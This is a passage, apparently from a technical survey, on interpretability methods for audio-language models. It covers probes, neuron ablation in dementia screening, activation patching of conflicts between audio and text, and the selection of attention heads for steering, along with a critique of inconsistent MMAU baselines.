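These ratings show that a feature's name suits the clips that activate it most strongly. They don't show what activates the feature more weakly, because the experts heard only its most representative clips. Faisal and colleagues also named only the 5,000 most coherent features of roughly 33,000, so we can conclude little about the others from these results.

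Koriagin and colleagues ran a stricter test on their speech generator. They used each feature's five strongest examples to write a label, then asked a model to use only that label to pick out weaker examples of the feature from among examples of other features. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that a genuine example gets a higher rating than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labels scored 0.921 for features that respond to text, 0.653 for those that respond to speech, and 0.558 for those that respond to both.

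The gap is partly due to the evidence that the labelling model receives. For a text feature, it receives a marked word in context, such as "British" in a description of an accent, while for an audio feature it receives a one-second clip in which the relevant sound lasts 40 milliseconds and may have no everyday name. Aparin and colleagues had the same difficulty with a feature that responded to the syllable "ba". Their captioning software, trained mainly on music and other sounds, described the feature as "a man is speaking".

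Another reason may be that the labelling model doesn't detect some acoustic differences. Koriagin and colleagues used the same Gemini model to write and score the labels, and they warn that this could inflate the scores, since the model might repeat its own mistakes. For audio, missed differences could also lower the scores. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, was among those that performed near chance in Ryu and Yanaka's test of simple acoustic changes. A low score may therefore mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or that the model judging it failed to detect what the examples had in common. Human listeners would help distinguish between these two explanations.

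An auditor can partly avoid this problem by changing a feature and listening to the result. When Koriagin and colleagues strengthened a feature labelled as laughter, a separate classifier's estimate of the probability of laughter in the generated speech rose from 0.015 to 0.791. For the delivery firm's question, though, a probe is the better tool, because the firm knows which two words it needs to tell apart and a probe doesn't require anyone to name features.

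### Information that is present and information that decides

Any of the three methods can find information that the model doesn't use in its answer, so researchers follow up with interventions. Sometimes these confirm that the model uses the information. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a concept in both sound and text, such as an angry voice and the sentence "The speaker feels angry." They found many more shared neurons when the sound and text matched than when they didn't.

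The researchers then shifted the shared neurons in a direction calculated from text alone, while the model processed audio. For 42 of 72 combinations of model and label, this raised the number of answers that matched the label significantly more than shifting random neurons did. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-Omni described silence as "happy" every time, compared with 20 per cent of the time without the shift and at most 45 per cent with random neurons. These neurons can therefore influence what the model reports about a sound.

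Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, also show that the parts of a model that influence its answer can differ from the parts that hold relevant information. They used recordings from the Cookie Theft task, a long-established test in which people describe a picture of a kitchen scene. They gave eight open models the recordings, the transcripts or both, and asked whether each speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the options the second time, to cancel out any preference for the letter A or B.

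The main collection, Pitt, includes healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy ranged from 49 to 75 per cent depending on the model and input. This is an average over the two groups, so guessing would score 50 per cent. MOSS-Audio-8B classified every speaker as impaired. Five models were reliable enough for the researchers to examine their internals.

#### Switching off half a per cent of the neurons

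For each model and type of input, Zhao and colleagues selected 15 healthy and 15 impaired speakers whom the model had classified correctly with some confidence. They measured how often each neuron in the language model's MLPs was active for each group. They put the 0.5 per cent of neurons most skewed towards healthy speakers in one set, or mask, and the 0.5 per cent most skewed towards impaired speakers in another. They then set the neurons in a mask to zero and compared the effect with that of 20 matched random masks.

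In three of the five models, some masks changed decisions far more than the random ones did. The effect was largest in Kimi-Audio when it was given a recording and a transcript that marked pauses and hesitations. Switching off its "healthy" neurons, 2,652 out of 530,432, changed 88 per cent of its correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with an average of 16 per cent for the random masks. The published accuracy figures imply that the model had classified 26 of the 40 healthy speakers correctly, so the "healthy" mask changed its answer for 23 of them and the random masks for about four on average.

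That was one of 24 masks, seven of which passed the researchers' test. Neurons that are active more often might have a larger effect whatever their role, so the researchers also compared the eight strongest masks with sets of equally active neurons. Six of the eight still had a larger effect in the expected direction than those sets.

However, these neurons mainly affected how readily the model labels speakers "impaired", and do not seem to store its evidence about a speaker. In the four strongest cases, switching them off moved most speakers' scores in the same direction. Adding one constant to every score would account for 61 to 91 per cent of the change, and the ranking of speakers by likelihood of impairment stayed much the same. Masks that the researchers had found using speech alone also shifted decisions based on transcripts alone, so the neurons are not specific to the sound of a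 voice.

#### Reading a diagnosis from almost any neurons

Zhao and colleagues then measured how much information about impairment they could read from the selected neurons. They trained a linear classifier on the neurons' average activations for 297 recordings and tested it on 107 other people. Its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the model and input. The models' own answers scored between 0.67 and 0.84.

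Classifiers trained on random neurons did about as well, as did classifiers trained on all of them. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the transcripts, with no audio-language model, scored 0.91. These results argue against the idea that the models contain a good diagnosis that does not appear in their answers. Most of the gap between 0.67–0.84 and 0.92–0.97 therefore reflects the advantage of training on labelled examples, in a collection where healthy and impaired speakers use noticeably different words.

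The selected neurons may hold a little more information than others. With eight neurons, the top-ranked ones outperformed random ones by 0.118 on average, but no single comparison was statistically significant after correction. With a few hundred neurons, the difference had mostly disappeared.

The same distinction applies to the delivery call. A probe may find "three" in thousands of neurons that have little effect on the reply. Switching off a small set of neurons may change the reply from "five" to "three", but those neurons may only control how heavily the model relies on written records and contain no information about what this caller said. To claim that the model registered the word and used it, the auditor needs both a probe that recovers the caller's number and an intervention whose effect depends on that number.

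### What a clinical overseer can conclude

If a vendor tells a memory clinic that its model's activations can be used to detect cognitive impairment with an AUC of 0.95, the clinic should ask how a simple word count performs on the same recordings. If the word count scores 0.91, as in this study, the activations add little that the clinic can rely on. The clinic should also ask for results from recordings made elsewhere. When Zhao and colleagues applied their Pitt classifiers to PROCESS-2, a newer collection that participants recorded remotely on their own devices, the AUC fell to between 0.76 and 0.82.

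Zhao and colleagues state that their experiments do not validate any of these models as a diagnostic tool, and that the neurons they found are not medical markers of impairment. The models' direct answers were wrong too often for clinical screening. The results also suggest that after every update, a clinic should recheck how many people the model flags, because a small internal change can turn many "healthy" answers into "impaired" ones while the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, hardly changes.

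The study also shows that a recording can reveal a diagnosis through cues other than the patient's speech. In the Pitt recordings, interviewers prompt impaired speakers more often, so the researchers removed the interviewers' speech. Seven recordings had a much lower sampling rate than the rest, and all seven came from people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. A model could have scored well on these by detecting muffled sound, so the researchers excluded them.

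Some transcripts in PROCESS-2 mark pauses and hesitations, while others are in plain prose. About half of the healthy speakers had plain transcripts, compared with a quarter of those with dementia, so style alone identifies a speaker's group with about 63 per cent balanced accuracy. The researchers removed the visible markings and checked that their main effects held within each style.

The activations retained some traces of recording conditions. A classifier could predict a measure of sound quality from the activations for the Pitt recordings with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95, so sound quality was available as a shortcut. But it does not explain how well the classifiers separated the two groups. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that a linear classifier could use to predict sound quality, the AUC for impairment changed by no more than 0.014. Recording length does not explain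 the separation either, since it predicted impairment no better than chance.

The study did not test some problems that a clinic would face. People wrote all of its transcripts, but a clinic would probably use automatic ones, and recognisers such as Whisper are more likely to invent text when speech is halting. Equipment could also create a new shortcut, for example if the dementia ward and the general clinic used different microphones. To check for this, staff could record the same people on both microphones and see whether their scores change.

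## Tracing which layers and circuits decide between sound and text

Suppose a caller says "three", the case notes say "five", and the assistant replies "five", even though a probe finds "three" in its activations. The number in the notes displaced the number in the recording somewhere between the audio tokens and the reply, and activation patching can help an investigator find out where.

### Three runs and a recovery rate

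Chen and colleagues used a version of the method that takes three runs on the same question.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the original recording. The investigator saves its internal states and notes the probability it gives to the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run, silence of the same length replaces the recording. The number of audio tokens stays the same, so every position has a counterpart in the clean run.
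3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but at chosen layers and positions the investigator overwrites the model's state with the one from the clean run. Later layers then continue from the altered state.

The recovery rate is the share of the lost probability that the patch restores:

$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

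Suppose the model gives "three" a probability of 0.80 with the caller's words, 0.30 with silence and 0.70 after the patch. The recovery rate is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30), or 0.8, so the patched states restore four fifths of the probability that the recording added.

The ratio becomes unstable when the recording contributed little. With probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.53, the rate would be 2, although the three values are nearly the same. Chen and colleagues therefore exclude questions that the model gets wrong with the recording or right with silence, and those where the recording does not raise the probability of the correct answer, so their findings apply only to cases in which the model needed the sound and used it successfully. Where there are two options, as with a speaker's gender, lucky guesses in the silent run could remove about half the questions.

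### When the text positions receive the sound

Chen and colleagues tested two DeSTA models, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral on questions about animal sounds and about speakers' emotion, gender and language. Each prompt listed the options and ended mid-sentence, for example with "The speaker's gender is", so the next token was the answer. The researchers first patched all the text positions together, one layer at a time.

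The design fixes both ends of the curve. Before the first layer, no text position contains information from the audio, so the patch changes nothing and the recovery rate is 0. After the last layer, the final position already holds the clean run's answer, so the rate is 1. The models differ in where the curve rises. In the DeSTA models, it rises gradually and levels off after layer 15. In the two Qwen models, it stays near zero through the early layers and climbs steeply between about layers 18 and 31. Voxtral reaches its maximum earliest, for instance on emotion and gender.

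Chen and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models process sound and text separately for most of their depth. In Qwen3-Omni, Fan and colleagues could read words related to the sound from about the sixth of 48 layers. Both findings can be true because Fan and colleagues read the audio positions, while Chen and colleagues patched the text positions. Information can stay at the audio positions for many layers before attention heads copy it to the text positions. Patching the audio positions should then work in early layers and fail in late ones, which is what Fan and colleagues found. The two studies also used different generations of Qwen, so their layers may not correspond.

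Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in Qwen2-Audio itself. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, they estimated that the audio's influence on the answer peaks at layer 9, well before the layers where Chen and colleagues could recover answers from the text positions. An investigator who searched only the text positions in the first half of the network could wrongly conclude that the model had missed the caller's "three".

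Chen and colleagues also patched one text position at a time. The last token before the answer, which they call an information bottleneck, had the highest recovery rate in every model. This is partly inevitable, because the model computes its answer from that position. A smaller effect at the answer options, in the middle layers, is more informative. It appeared at the names of animals in the Qwen models and at the names of languages in DeSTA and Voxtral. Processing an option seems to make the model retrieve the relevant part of the sound. However, patching one position can miss information that is stored in several, because restoring a single copy may have little effect.

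None of these prompts contained a false claim, so the study shows only how sound reaches the answer when nothing contradicts it. Other experiments are needed to show what happens when the text and the sound conflict.

### The same recording with and without the false text

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Following*, compared two runs that differ only in whether the prompt contains the conflicting text. In one of their examples, an alarm sounds continuously for 23 seconds, the prompt describes the sound as "not constant", and the question is whether it is constant. The second run has the same alarm and question but no description. For each run, they calculated a margin between the two competing answers:

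$$M_A = s_A(y_a) - s_A(y_t), \qquad M_J = s_J(y_a) - s_J(y_t)$$

Here $y_a$ is the answer that the audio supports, and $y_t$ is the one that the text supports. The score $s$ is the logarithm of an answer's probability among the permitted answers. The subscript $A$ marks the run with audio alone, and $J$ marks the joint run with audio and false text. If the delivery assistant gives "three" a probability of 0.8 and "five" 0.2 without the notes, $M_A$ is 1.39. If adding the notes changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, $M_J$ is −2.20. Gao and colleagues call this change from positive to negative an arbitration reversal, because the model gives the audio's answer the higher probability until the text is added.

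They tested Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral Small and Kimi-Audio on 200 examples from each of four tasks. Three come from MCR-Bench, and the fourth is the English part of ALME, in which one detail of a transcript is wrong. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Task | Correct with false text | Correct with the text removed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyday sounds | 18.2% | 85.0% | 69.3% |
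| Vocal sounds, such as coughs and sighs | 14.4% | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Emotion in speech | 5.0% | 48.9% | 56.6% |
| Speech with a wrong transcript | 34.4% | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| Average | 18.0% | 76.6% | 64.1% |

The last task is closest to the delivery firm's problem, and it gives the clearest evidence that models can recognise a word and still answer from the text. Qwen3-Omni answered correctly 99.0 per cent of the time without the transcript and 25.0 per cent with it.

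Emotion is different because the models named the wrong emotion in about half the clips even with no false text. Their accuracy was much better than chance, which is 14 per cent with seven options, but part of the problem is that they do not recognise emotion reliably. A firm that fixed only the conflict with text would still have a poor emotion detector.

The reversal figure for emotion also overstates how often the text overrode an emotion the model had recognised. It is higher than the share of clips the models got right without text, because the margin compares only two of the seven emotions. A model may rate "fearful" above the false "sad" and still answer "angry". If a model could not recognise emotion at all, its first margin would still be positive about half the time by chance. Since the models followed the false text in 92 per cent of emotion cases, chance alone could produce reversals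 in about 46 per cent, compared with the reported 56.6 per cent.

Luck matters less in the other tasks. The questions about everyday sounds are yes-or-no, and the models got 15 per cent wrong without the text. If those errors were all failed guesses, about as many guesses would have succeeded, which could account for up to 15 of the 69.3 points. For the wrong transcripts, lucky guesses could account for at most 3.5 points by the same reasoning.

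The alarm prompt does not specify which source takes priority, so a reversal is not necessarily a fault. But instructions made only a small difference. When Gao and colleagues told two of the models to prioritise the audio, the share of answers that followed it rose from 15.0 to 21.7 per cent on three of the tasks.

### What a patch at the answer position shows

To find where the reversal happens, Gao and colleagues copied states from the run without the false text into the joint run. They used only cases in which the first run gave the right answer and the joint run did not. Patching the last position before the answer restored the right answer in 81 per cent of cases on average, from 50 per cent for emotion to 98 per cent for everyday sounds. Patching the audio positions never restored it, and neither did patching the question and instructions.

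The order of the prompt guarantees that patching the audio positions has no effect, a result that Gao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the problem is not in perception. In their published example, the recording comes first, then the false description, then the question. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the audio positions have identical states in both runs, and patching them changes nothing, whatever the cause of the error.

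The order of the prompt does support their conclusion in another way, because a description that comes after the recording cannot change what the audio positions contain. Those positions therefore contained the same information about the alarm in the runs with and without the description. The delivery firm could not assume this if its case notes came before the call, but patching the audio positions would then be a real test.

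The high success rate at the answer position also needs careful interpretation, because the last-layer state there determines the output and copying it transfers a finished answer. In controls on everyday sounds, Gao and colleagues patched Qwen2-Audio with states from other recordings. The patch worked in 107 of 110 cases when the other recording had the same correct answer, and in none of 90 when it had the opposite answer. The patch was therefore carrying "yes" or "no", and could work without evidence about the particular alarm.

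The patch starts to work in the middle-to-late layers, where the models seem to settle on an answer. In the models examined more closely, patching only a layer's attention output or only its MLP output restored little. The decision seems to build up over several layers, through both attention and MLPs, so an investigator is unlikely to find one faulty part.

Probes give better evidence that the model retains the answer from the audio. In Qwen2-Audio's late layers, probes could identify the correct vocal sound about 90 per cent of the time, with or without the false text. But when Gao and colleagues trained a probe on runs without the false text and applied it to runs with the text, accuracy fell from 79 per cent in the early layers to 8.7 per cent in the late ones. Guessing among six sounds would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so the probe was systematically picking wrong sounds,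 probably the ones in the text. The model seems to represent the false answer in the form it normally uses for its answer, while keeping information about the real sound in another form.

An auditor who can see answer probabilities but not internal states can still learn much of this, because the direction in which the patches moved the answers closely matched the difference between the two runs' final scores (rank correlation 0.93). Gao and colleagues also used that difference to build a repair.

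### The route from the false claim to the answer

Gao and colleagues also patched the positions of the false description. This corrected every answer in the test at the first layer but none at layer 16, so the description's influence had already moved to other positions by then. But patching the answer position at layer 16 corrected only 7 per cent of answers, compared with all of them at layer 29. The positions of the question probably carried the claim in between.

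Banerjee and colleagues found more direct evidence of such a relay in Qwen2-Audio. Their prompts made a false claim about the speaker's emotion or gender, such as calling a woman's voice a man's. A probe on the encoder identified the speaker's gender perfectly from layer 13 onwards, and this information reached the language model. The researchers then blocked chosen positions from attending to the claim.

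| Positions blocked from drawing on the claim | Correct emotion | Correct gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.7% |
| Answer position only | 0% | 8.3% |
| All positions after the claim | 53.3% | 71.7% |

The claim evidently reaches the answer position through the question and answer options, so hiding it from the answer position alone does not help. Hiding it from every later position does help, but it also harms the model's general ability on the task. Scores on a check of that ability fell from 100 to 36.7 per cent for emotion and to 80 per cent for gender.

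Gao and colleagues found no effect when they patched the question and instructions, which might seem to contradict a relay through the question. The order of the prompt does not guarantee that result, because these positions come after the false description and could carry information from it. The claim may reach the answer both directly and through the question, in which case disrupting either route alone would leave the other open. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same prompts, but the possibility is a good reason not to dismiss a position because changing it alone has no effect.

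### Separate circuits for text and audio

A language model has so many attention heads and neurons that patching each one in turn would take an impractical number of runs. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, used attribution patching, which estimates all these effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if an activation changed slightly. The score for a component $v$ is

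$$S(v) = \big(a_v^{\text{clean}} - a_v^{\text{cf}}\big)^{\top} \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{a_v} F(\tilde e_k)$$

Here $a_v^{\text{clean}}$ is the component's activation for a sentence such as "married three times", and $a_v^{\text{cf}}$ is its activation for the counterfactual "married two times". $F$ is the difference between the two answers' scores. The researchers averaged the gradient of $F$ over $K = 5$ inputs $\tilde e_k$ on the path from one sentence to the other. If the two activations differ by 2 and the average gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6.

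Cho and colleagues did this separately for written and spoken sentences in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, using ALME sentences and synthetic voices. They took the highest-scoring components as a candidate circuit and gave all the others their activations from the counterfactual sentence. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F_{\text{circuit}} - F_{\text{cf}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{cf}}}$$

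The faithfulness score has the same form as the recovery rate. The smallest circuits to score above 0.8 contained 20 per cent of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 per cent in Ultravox. These circuits are too large to give a readable account of how their components connect. At the same size, audio circuits were generally less faithful than text circuits, which suggests that sound processing is spread across more components.

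The researchers then measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, corrected for chance. At the positions of the sentence, the overlap was about 0.01 in Qwen2-Audio and more than 0.40 in Ultravox. It was between 0.54 and 0.68 at the question and between 0.66 and 0.89 at the answer position. Swapping the text and audio circuits at the question and answer positions reduced performance only slightly, while swapping them at the sentence reduced it to nearly random. Text and audio therefore start in different circuits, at least in Qwen2-Audio, and end in largely shared ones.

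The early overlap in Ultravox fits Billa's finding that this model often gives the same answers as a cascade with the same backbone. Ultravox's adapter may turn speech into something the language model can process much like text. In that case, an investigator would have trouble isolating an audio circuit in the language model's early layers.

### Suppression or competition

In the main experiment, Cho and colleagues gave the models contradictory speech and text and replaced a circuit's activations with their average values. They did this to the text circuit at the text positions, the audio circuit at the audio positions, or both. The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio chose the answer that the audio supported.

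| Disputed detail | Intact model | Without text circuit | Without audio circuit | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Negation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Number | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Length of time | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio, which would mean that the text weakens the audio's own contribution. A simpler possibility is competition, in which both contribute at full strength and the text contributes more.

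The ablations do not distinguish between the two accounts. The model had to choose between two answers, so removing the evidence for one would favour the other under either account. Similarly, deleting the incorrect transcript raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on ALME from 37.5 to 96.0 per cent in tests by Gao and colleagues.

Removing the audio circuit made audio-supported answers rarer in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. This is evidence that the text does not suppress the audio completely, since removing the circuit would then have made no difference. In Ultravox, the rate of these answers fell from 0.37 to 0.04 for adjectives and from 0.18 to zero for numbers. The exception was negation in Qwen2-Audio, where the rate rose slightly. Cho and colleagues compare these results with the intact model and not with a matched random control, which is a weakness when an ablation covers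 up to a fifth of the components.

Comparing three margins, which requires only answer probabilities, could help show whether the text suppresses the audio or competes with it. Suppose the recording alone gives the audio's answer a margin of +2, and the false text alone gives it −3. If the sources simply compete, their effects should roughly add, giving a margin of about −1 when both are present. If the text suppresses the audio, the audio should contribute less, and the margin should be closer to −3. The investigator would first have to subtract any preference the model has for one answer when it receives neither source. Even then, a small departure from −1 would prove little, because networks rarely combine inputs exactly by addition.

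Input order also affects whether a model follows the sound or the text. Qwen2-Audio followed the text 70 to 71 per cent of the time when the text came after the audio, but only 47 to 50 per cent of the time when the text came first. Ultravox favoured text in either order. Gao and colleagues' example prompt puts the text last, so part of the text's advantage in their Qwen2-Audio results may come from its position. But Banerjee and colleagues found that order made little difference for most models when the claim was about emotion or gender. The delivery firm can easily check for this effect by moving the case notes from after the call to before it and comparing the answers.

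### When the picture overrides the sound

Models that take video as well as sound have a similar problem with pictures. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni on 250 ordinary video clips and 250 with a soundtrack from an unrelated video. A language model scored Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions against human descriptions of the sound. The average score was 60 per cent for ordinary clips and 23 per cent for mismatched ones. In one clip, a helicopter flies over a city while a baby cries and a child speaks on the soundtrack. Qwen2.5-Omni reported the sound of a helicopter and called it "clear and distinct", though it also mentioned the child.

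The researchers also scored the words that the logit lens produced at the audio positions. For the mismatched clips, this internal score was 61.4 per cent, compared with 23 for the written descriptions. They conclude that the model registers the sounds but fails to use them when it writes. The gap probably exaggerates this failure, because the internal score measures only how many of the real sounds appear among the words, while the score for written descriptions also falls when the model invents sounds. Two other models, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1, showed gaps in the same direction.

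To find the layers where video overrides audio, Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the generated words from drawing on the video or the audio, nine layers at a time. When the clips were mismatched, blocking the video in the deepest layers improved descriptions of the sound by about 50 per cent in relative terms, while blocking the audio there made them up to 50 per cent worse. As with text, the first result shows that the video interferes with the answer, but not whether it weakens the audio signal itself, because removing a competing input would help either way.

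Blocking the audio also showed that attention weights can mislead, because a small weight can still carry information that the answer needs. In the first few layers, 40 to 50 per cent of the generated words' attention went to the audio, and in later layers almost none did. Yet blocking the audio did the most damage in the last layers.

With ordinary clips, blocking the audio lowered the scores for describing sound by only about 10 per cent, since the model could infer most sounds from the picture. Selvakumar and colleagues traced this reliance on the picture to the model's origins by giving the same videos, without sound, to Qwen2.5-VL, the related model that processes only text and images. For 66 per cent of the words that Qwen2.5-Omni used to describe sounds, Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction was the same word, and for 85 per cent the word was among its top three. Training on audio had apparently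 changed these descriptions very little. An evaluator who tests such a model only on ordinary videos could mistake accurate inferences from the picture for an ability to use sound.

*Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* (2026) also places the decision late in the network, in a study of VideoLLaMA 2-7B-AV. It reports that the model commits to an answer at about layer 25.5, while 21 attention heads it associates with resolving conflicts lie in layers 15 to 18. The paper interprets this as the model detecting the conflict early and overriding it later. The order of the layers alone does not establish this, and the model performed near chance on conflicting examples, so those heads may never have produced a usable signal. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (2026) reports that training the same model to align sound and video more closely in time changed which answer it tended to give,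 but did not make it better at judging whether they matched.

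## Finding and testing the attention heads that use audio

The circuits that Cho and colleagues found in Qwen2-Audio contained a fifth of its components, too many to examine one by one. Other researchers look for the few attention heads that matter most. If the delivery firm knew which heads carry the caller's "three" to the answer position, it could check whether they were active during a call. There is good evidence that a small set of heads can control which part of a recording a model describes, but it is much less certain that those heads specialise in audio.

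### Twenty heads out of 1,024

Glazer and colleagues searched for attention heads that use audio in Qwen2-Audio and in R1-AQA, a further-trained version of the same model. They measured each head's audio share, the fraction of its attention from the last prompt position that goes to the audio tokens. They then calculated the correlation $\rho$ between a head's audio share and whether the model answered correctly over a set of multiple-choice calibration questions. They kept the 20 heads with the largest correlations, positive or negative, and called them audio specialists. These can include heads that attend more to the audio when the model is wrong.

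To judge a single answer, they combined the heads into a listening score:

$$A(x) = \frac{\sum_h \rho_h\, a_h(x)}{\sum_h |\rho_h|}$$

Here $a_h(x)$ is head $h$'s audio share on question $x$. Take three heads with correlations of 0.30, 0.20 and −0.10, and audio shares of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. The numerator is 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.09, the denominator is 0.60, and the score is 0.15. If the third head's share fell to 0.10, the score would rise to 0.22, even though the model would be directing less attention to the audio. The score measures how closely the pattern of attention resembles the pattern associated with correct answers, which is not quite what "listening" suggests.

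A head can correlate with correctness by chance. If 1,024 independent heads had nothing to do with correctness, the top 20 on 100 calibration questions would still have correlations beyond about 0.23, positive or negative. Glazer and colleagues do not give the size of their calibration set, but they guard against this by testing the score on separate questions. They report that it predicted correct answers better than random heads did, but they give no figure for how well.

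Using separate questions does not guard against confounding. A longer clip has more audio tokens, so many heads will probably give the audio more weight. If questions about long clips were also easier, those heads' attention to the audio would correlate with correct answers regardless of whether they helped produce them. A second test is more convincing because it depends on the sound's effect on the answer. The score was higher on questions where replacing the recording with silence changed the model's answer.

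### Pushing the answer away from silence

Glazer and colleagues then used the heads to steer the model, in four steps.

1. Run the model on the recording and again on silence of the same length. After each layer, save the residual stream at the last position of the prompt.
2. In every layer that contains at least one of the 20 heads, subtract the silent run's vector from the recording's. What the text contributes is largely the same in both runs, so much of it cancels.
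3. Weight each layer's difference by the share of the 20 heads it contains, and add up the results. A layer with four of the heads gets a weight of 0.2.
4. Multiply the sum by a strength $\beta$ and add it to the vector from which the model computes its answer.

In symbols, with $n_\ell$ for the number of chosen heads in layer $\ell$:

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{final}}^{\text{aud}} + \beta \sum_{\ell} \frac{n_\ell}{20}\big(h_\ell^{\text{aud}} - h_\ell^{\text{sil}}\big)$$

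They also tried a narrower method that uses only the chosen heads' outputs. It takes the difference between each head's output with the recording and with silence, and adds it back in that head's layer. The table shows accuracy on MMAU's 1,000 public questions.

| Method | Qwen2-Audio | R1-AQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.20% | 64.50% |
| Outputs of 20 random heads | 49.42% | 64.02% |
| Difference from the best single layer | 53.82% | 65.21% |
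| Outputs of the 20 chosen heads | 54.30% | 67.80% |
| Layers weighted by number of chosen heads | 57.25% | 69.40% |

As a control for the layer-weighted method, the researchers chose heads at random and followed the same four steps. This raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points, depending on the number of heads, and R1-AQA's by 1.0 to 2.0. They conclude that the discovered heads cause the rest of the method's gain.

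The layer-weighted method cannot show this, because the heads enter the formula only through $n_\ell$. Any other 20 heads with the same number in each layer would produce the same steering and the same 57.25 per cent. The chosen heads in Qwen2-Audio lie in nine layers between 14 and 26, while 20 random heads would on average spread over about 15 of the 32 layers. Many of those would be early layers, where Chen and colleagues found little information from the sound at the text positions. The result is therefore evidence about which layers to use. The narrower method gives better evidence about the heads themselves. With that method, the chosen heads beat random ones by 4.9 points on Qwen2-Audio and 3.8 on R1-AQA.

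The results from the two models are also not independent, because R1-AQA was made by training Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on about 38,000 questions about audio (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning*).

### How much of the gain is better use of sound

Foo and colleagues measured Qwen2-Audio at 63.9 per cent on MMAU without steering, well above the 57.25 per cent that Glazer and colleagues reported with steering. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. Glazer and colleagues used the Instruct version, while Foo and colleagues write only "Qwen2-Audio-7B", which could also mean the base version. That seems unlikely, since the base version scored 5.24 per cent in *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, because it does not follow instructions to choose an option.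 The teams may also have used different questions. The benchmark's developers revised about a quarter of the questions and answers in May 2025, according to its code repository, and neither team states which version it used.

The scoring method makes a large difference even when the checkpoint is known. In *Audio-CoT*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the Instruct version on the 1,000 questions. It scored 48.80 per cent when they extracted its choices with fixed rules, and 55.60 per cent when they had GPT-4o-mini put the same answers into a standard form. Foo and colleagues used rules first, then a language model for answers the rules could not parse. On 185 answers with awkward formatting, the language model agreed with human graders 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 26.0 per cent for simple text matching. The *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026) includes the official leaderboard's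 figure for the revised questions.

| Unsteered Qwen2-Audio, as tested by | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Fixed rules | 48.80% |
| Sakshi and colleagues | Fixed rules | 49.20% |
| Ma and colleagues | Answers standardised by GPT-4o-mini | 55.60% |
| Official leaderboard, revised questions | Not given | 59.60% |
| Foo and colleagues | Rules, then a language model | 63.9% |

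Glazer and colleagues describe another method, which counts the option whose letter has the highest score as the model's answer. This avoids formatting problems, so its results would probably differ from those of fixed rules. Yet their unsteered scores for Qwen2-Audio match those of Sakshi and colleagues to the second decimal in speech, sound and music. The music score of 50.98 per cent does not correspond to a whole number of the 334 music questions, so two teams are unlikely to have arrived at it independently. The unsteered scores for R1-AQA also match those of Li and colleagues in all three areas. Glazer and colleagues probably took both baselines from the earlier papers, in which case the 8-point gain may combine the effect of steering with a change of scoring.

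If the standardised answers of Ma and colleagues are the right comparison, steering gained only 1.65 points overall. Scores would have risen by 5.4 points for speech and 1.0 for music, and fallen by 1.1 for other sounds. The result with random heads suggests that this estimate of the gain is too low. The model steered with random heads scored 49.42 per cent, presumably by the letter method, so the unsteered model would probably score about the same by that method, unless steering with random heads did harm. An unsteered run with the letter method would settle this. Until one is published, the safest estimates come from comparing chosen heads with random ones, and they range from about 3 to 6 points.

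Glazer and colleagues also do not say where their labelled calibration questions came from. The benchmark's developers have released answers only for the 1,000 public questions. Glazer and colleagues report results on all 1,000 and state that they never tuned on them. Any overlap between the calibration and test questions would inflate the gain.

Even a real gain in accuracy may not come from better use of sound. *Omni-R1* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an audio-language model on text alone improved its answers about audio almost as much as fine-tuning on audio did. Steering with the difference between a recording and silence depends more directly on the sound, but part of that difference may be common to all recordings and only make the model answer more decisively. To check, an investigator could steer each answer with the difference vector from an unrelated recording. If accuracy rose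 just as much, the gain would not be due to the sound of the particular clip. The MMAU results also do not show that steering would make the delivery assistant follow "three" over the "five" in its notes, because MMAU contains no false transcripts.

### Heads chosen without any audio

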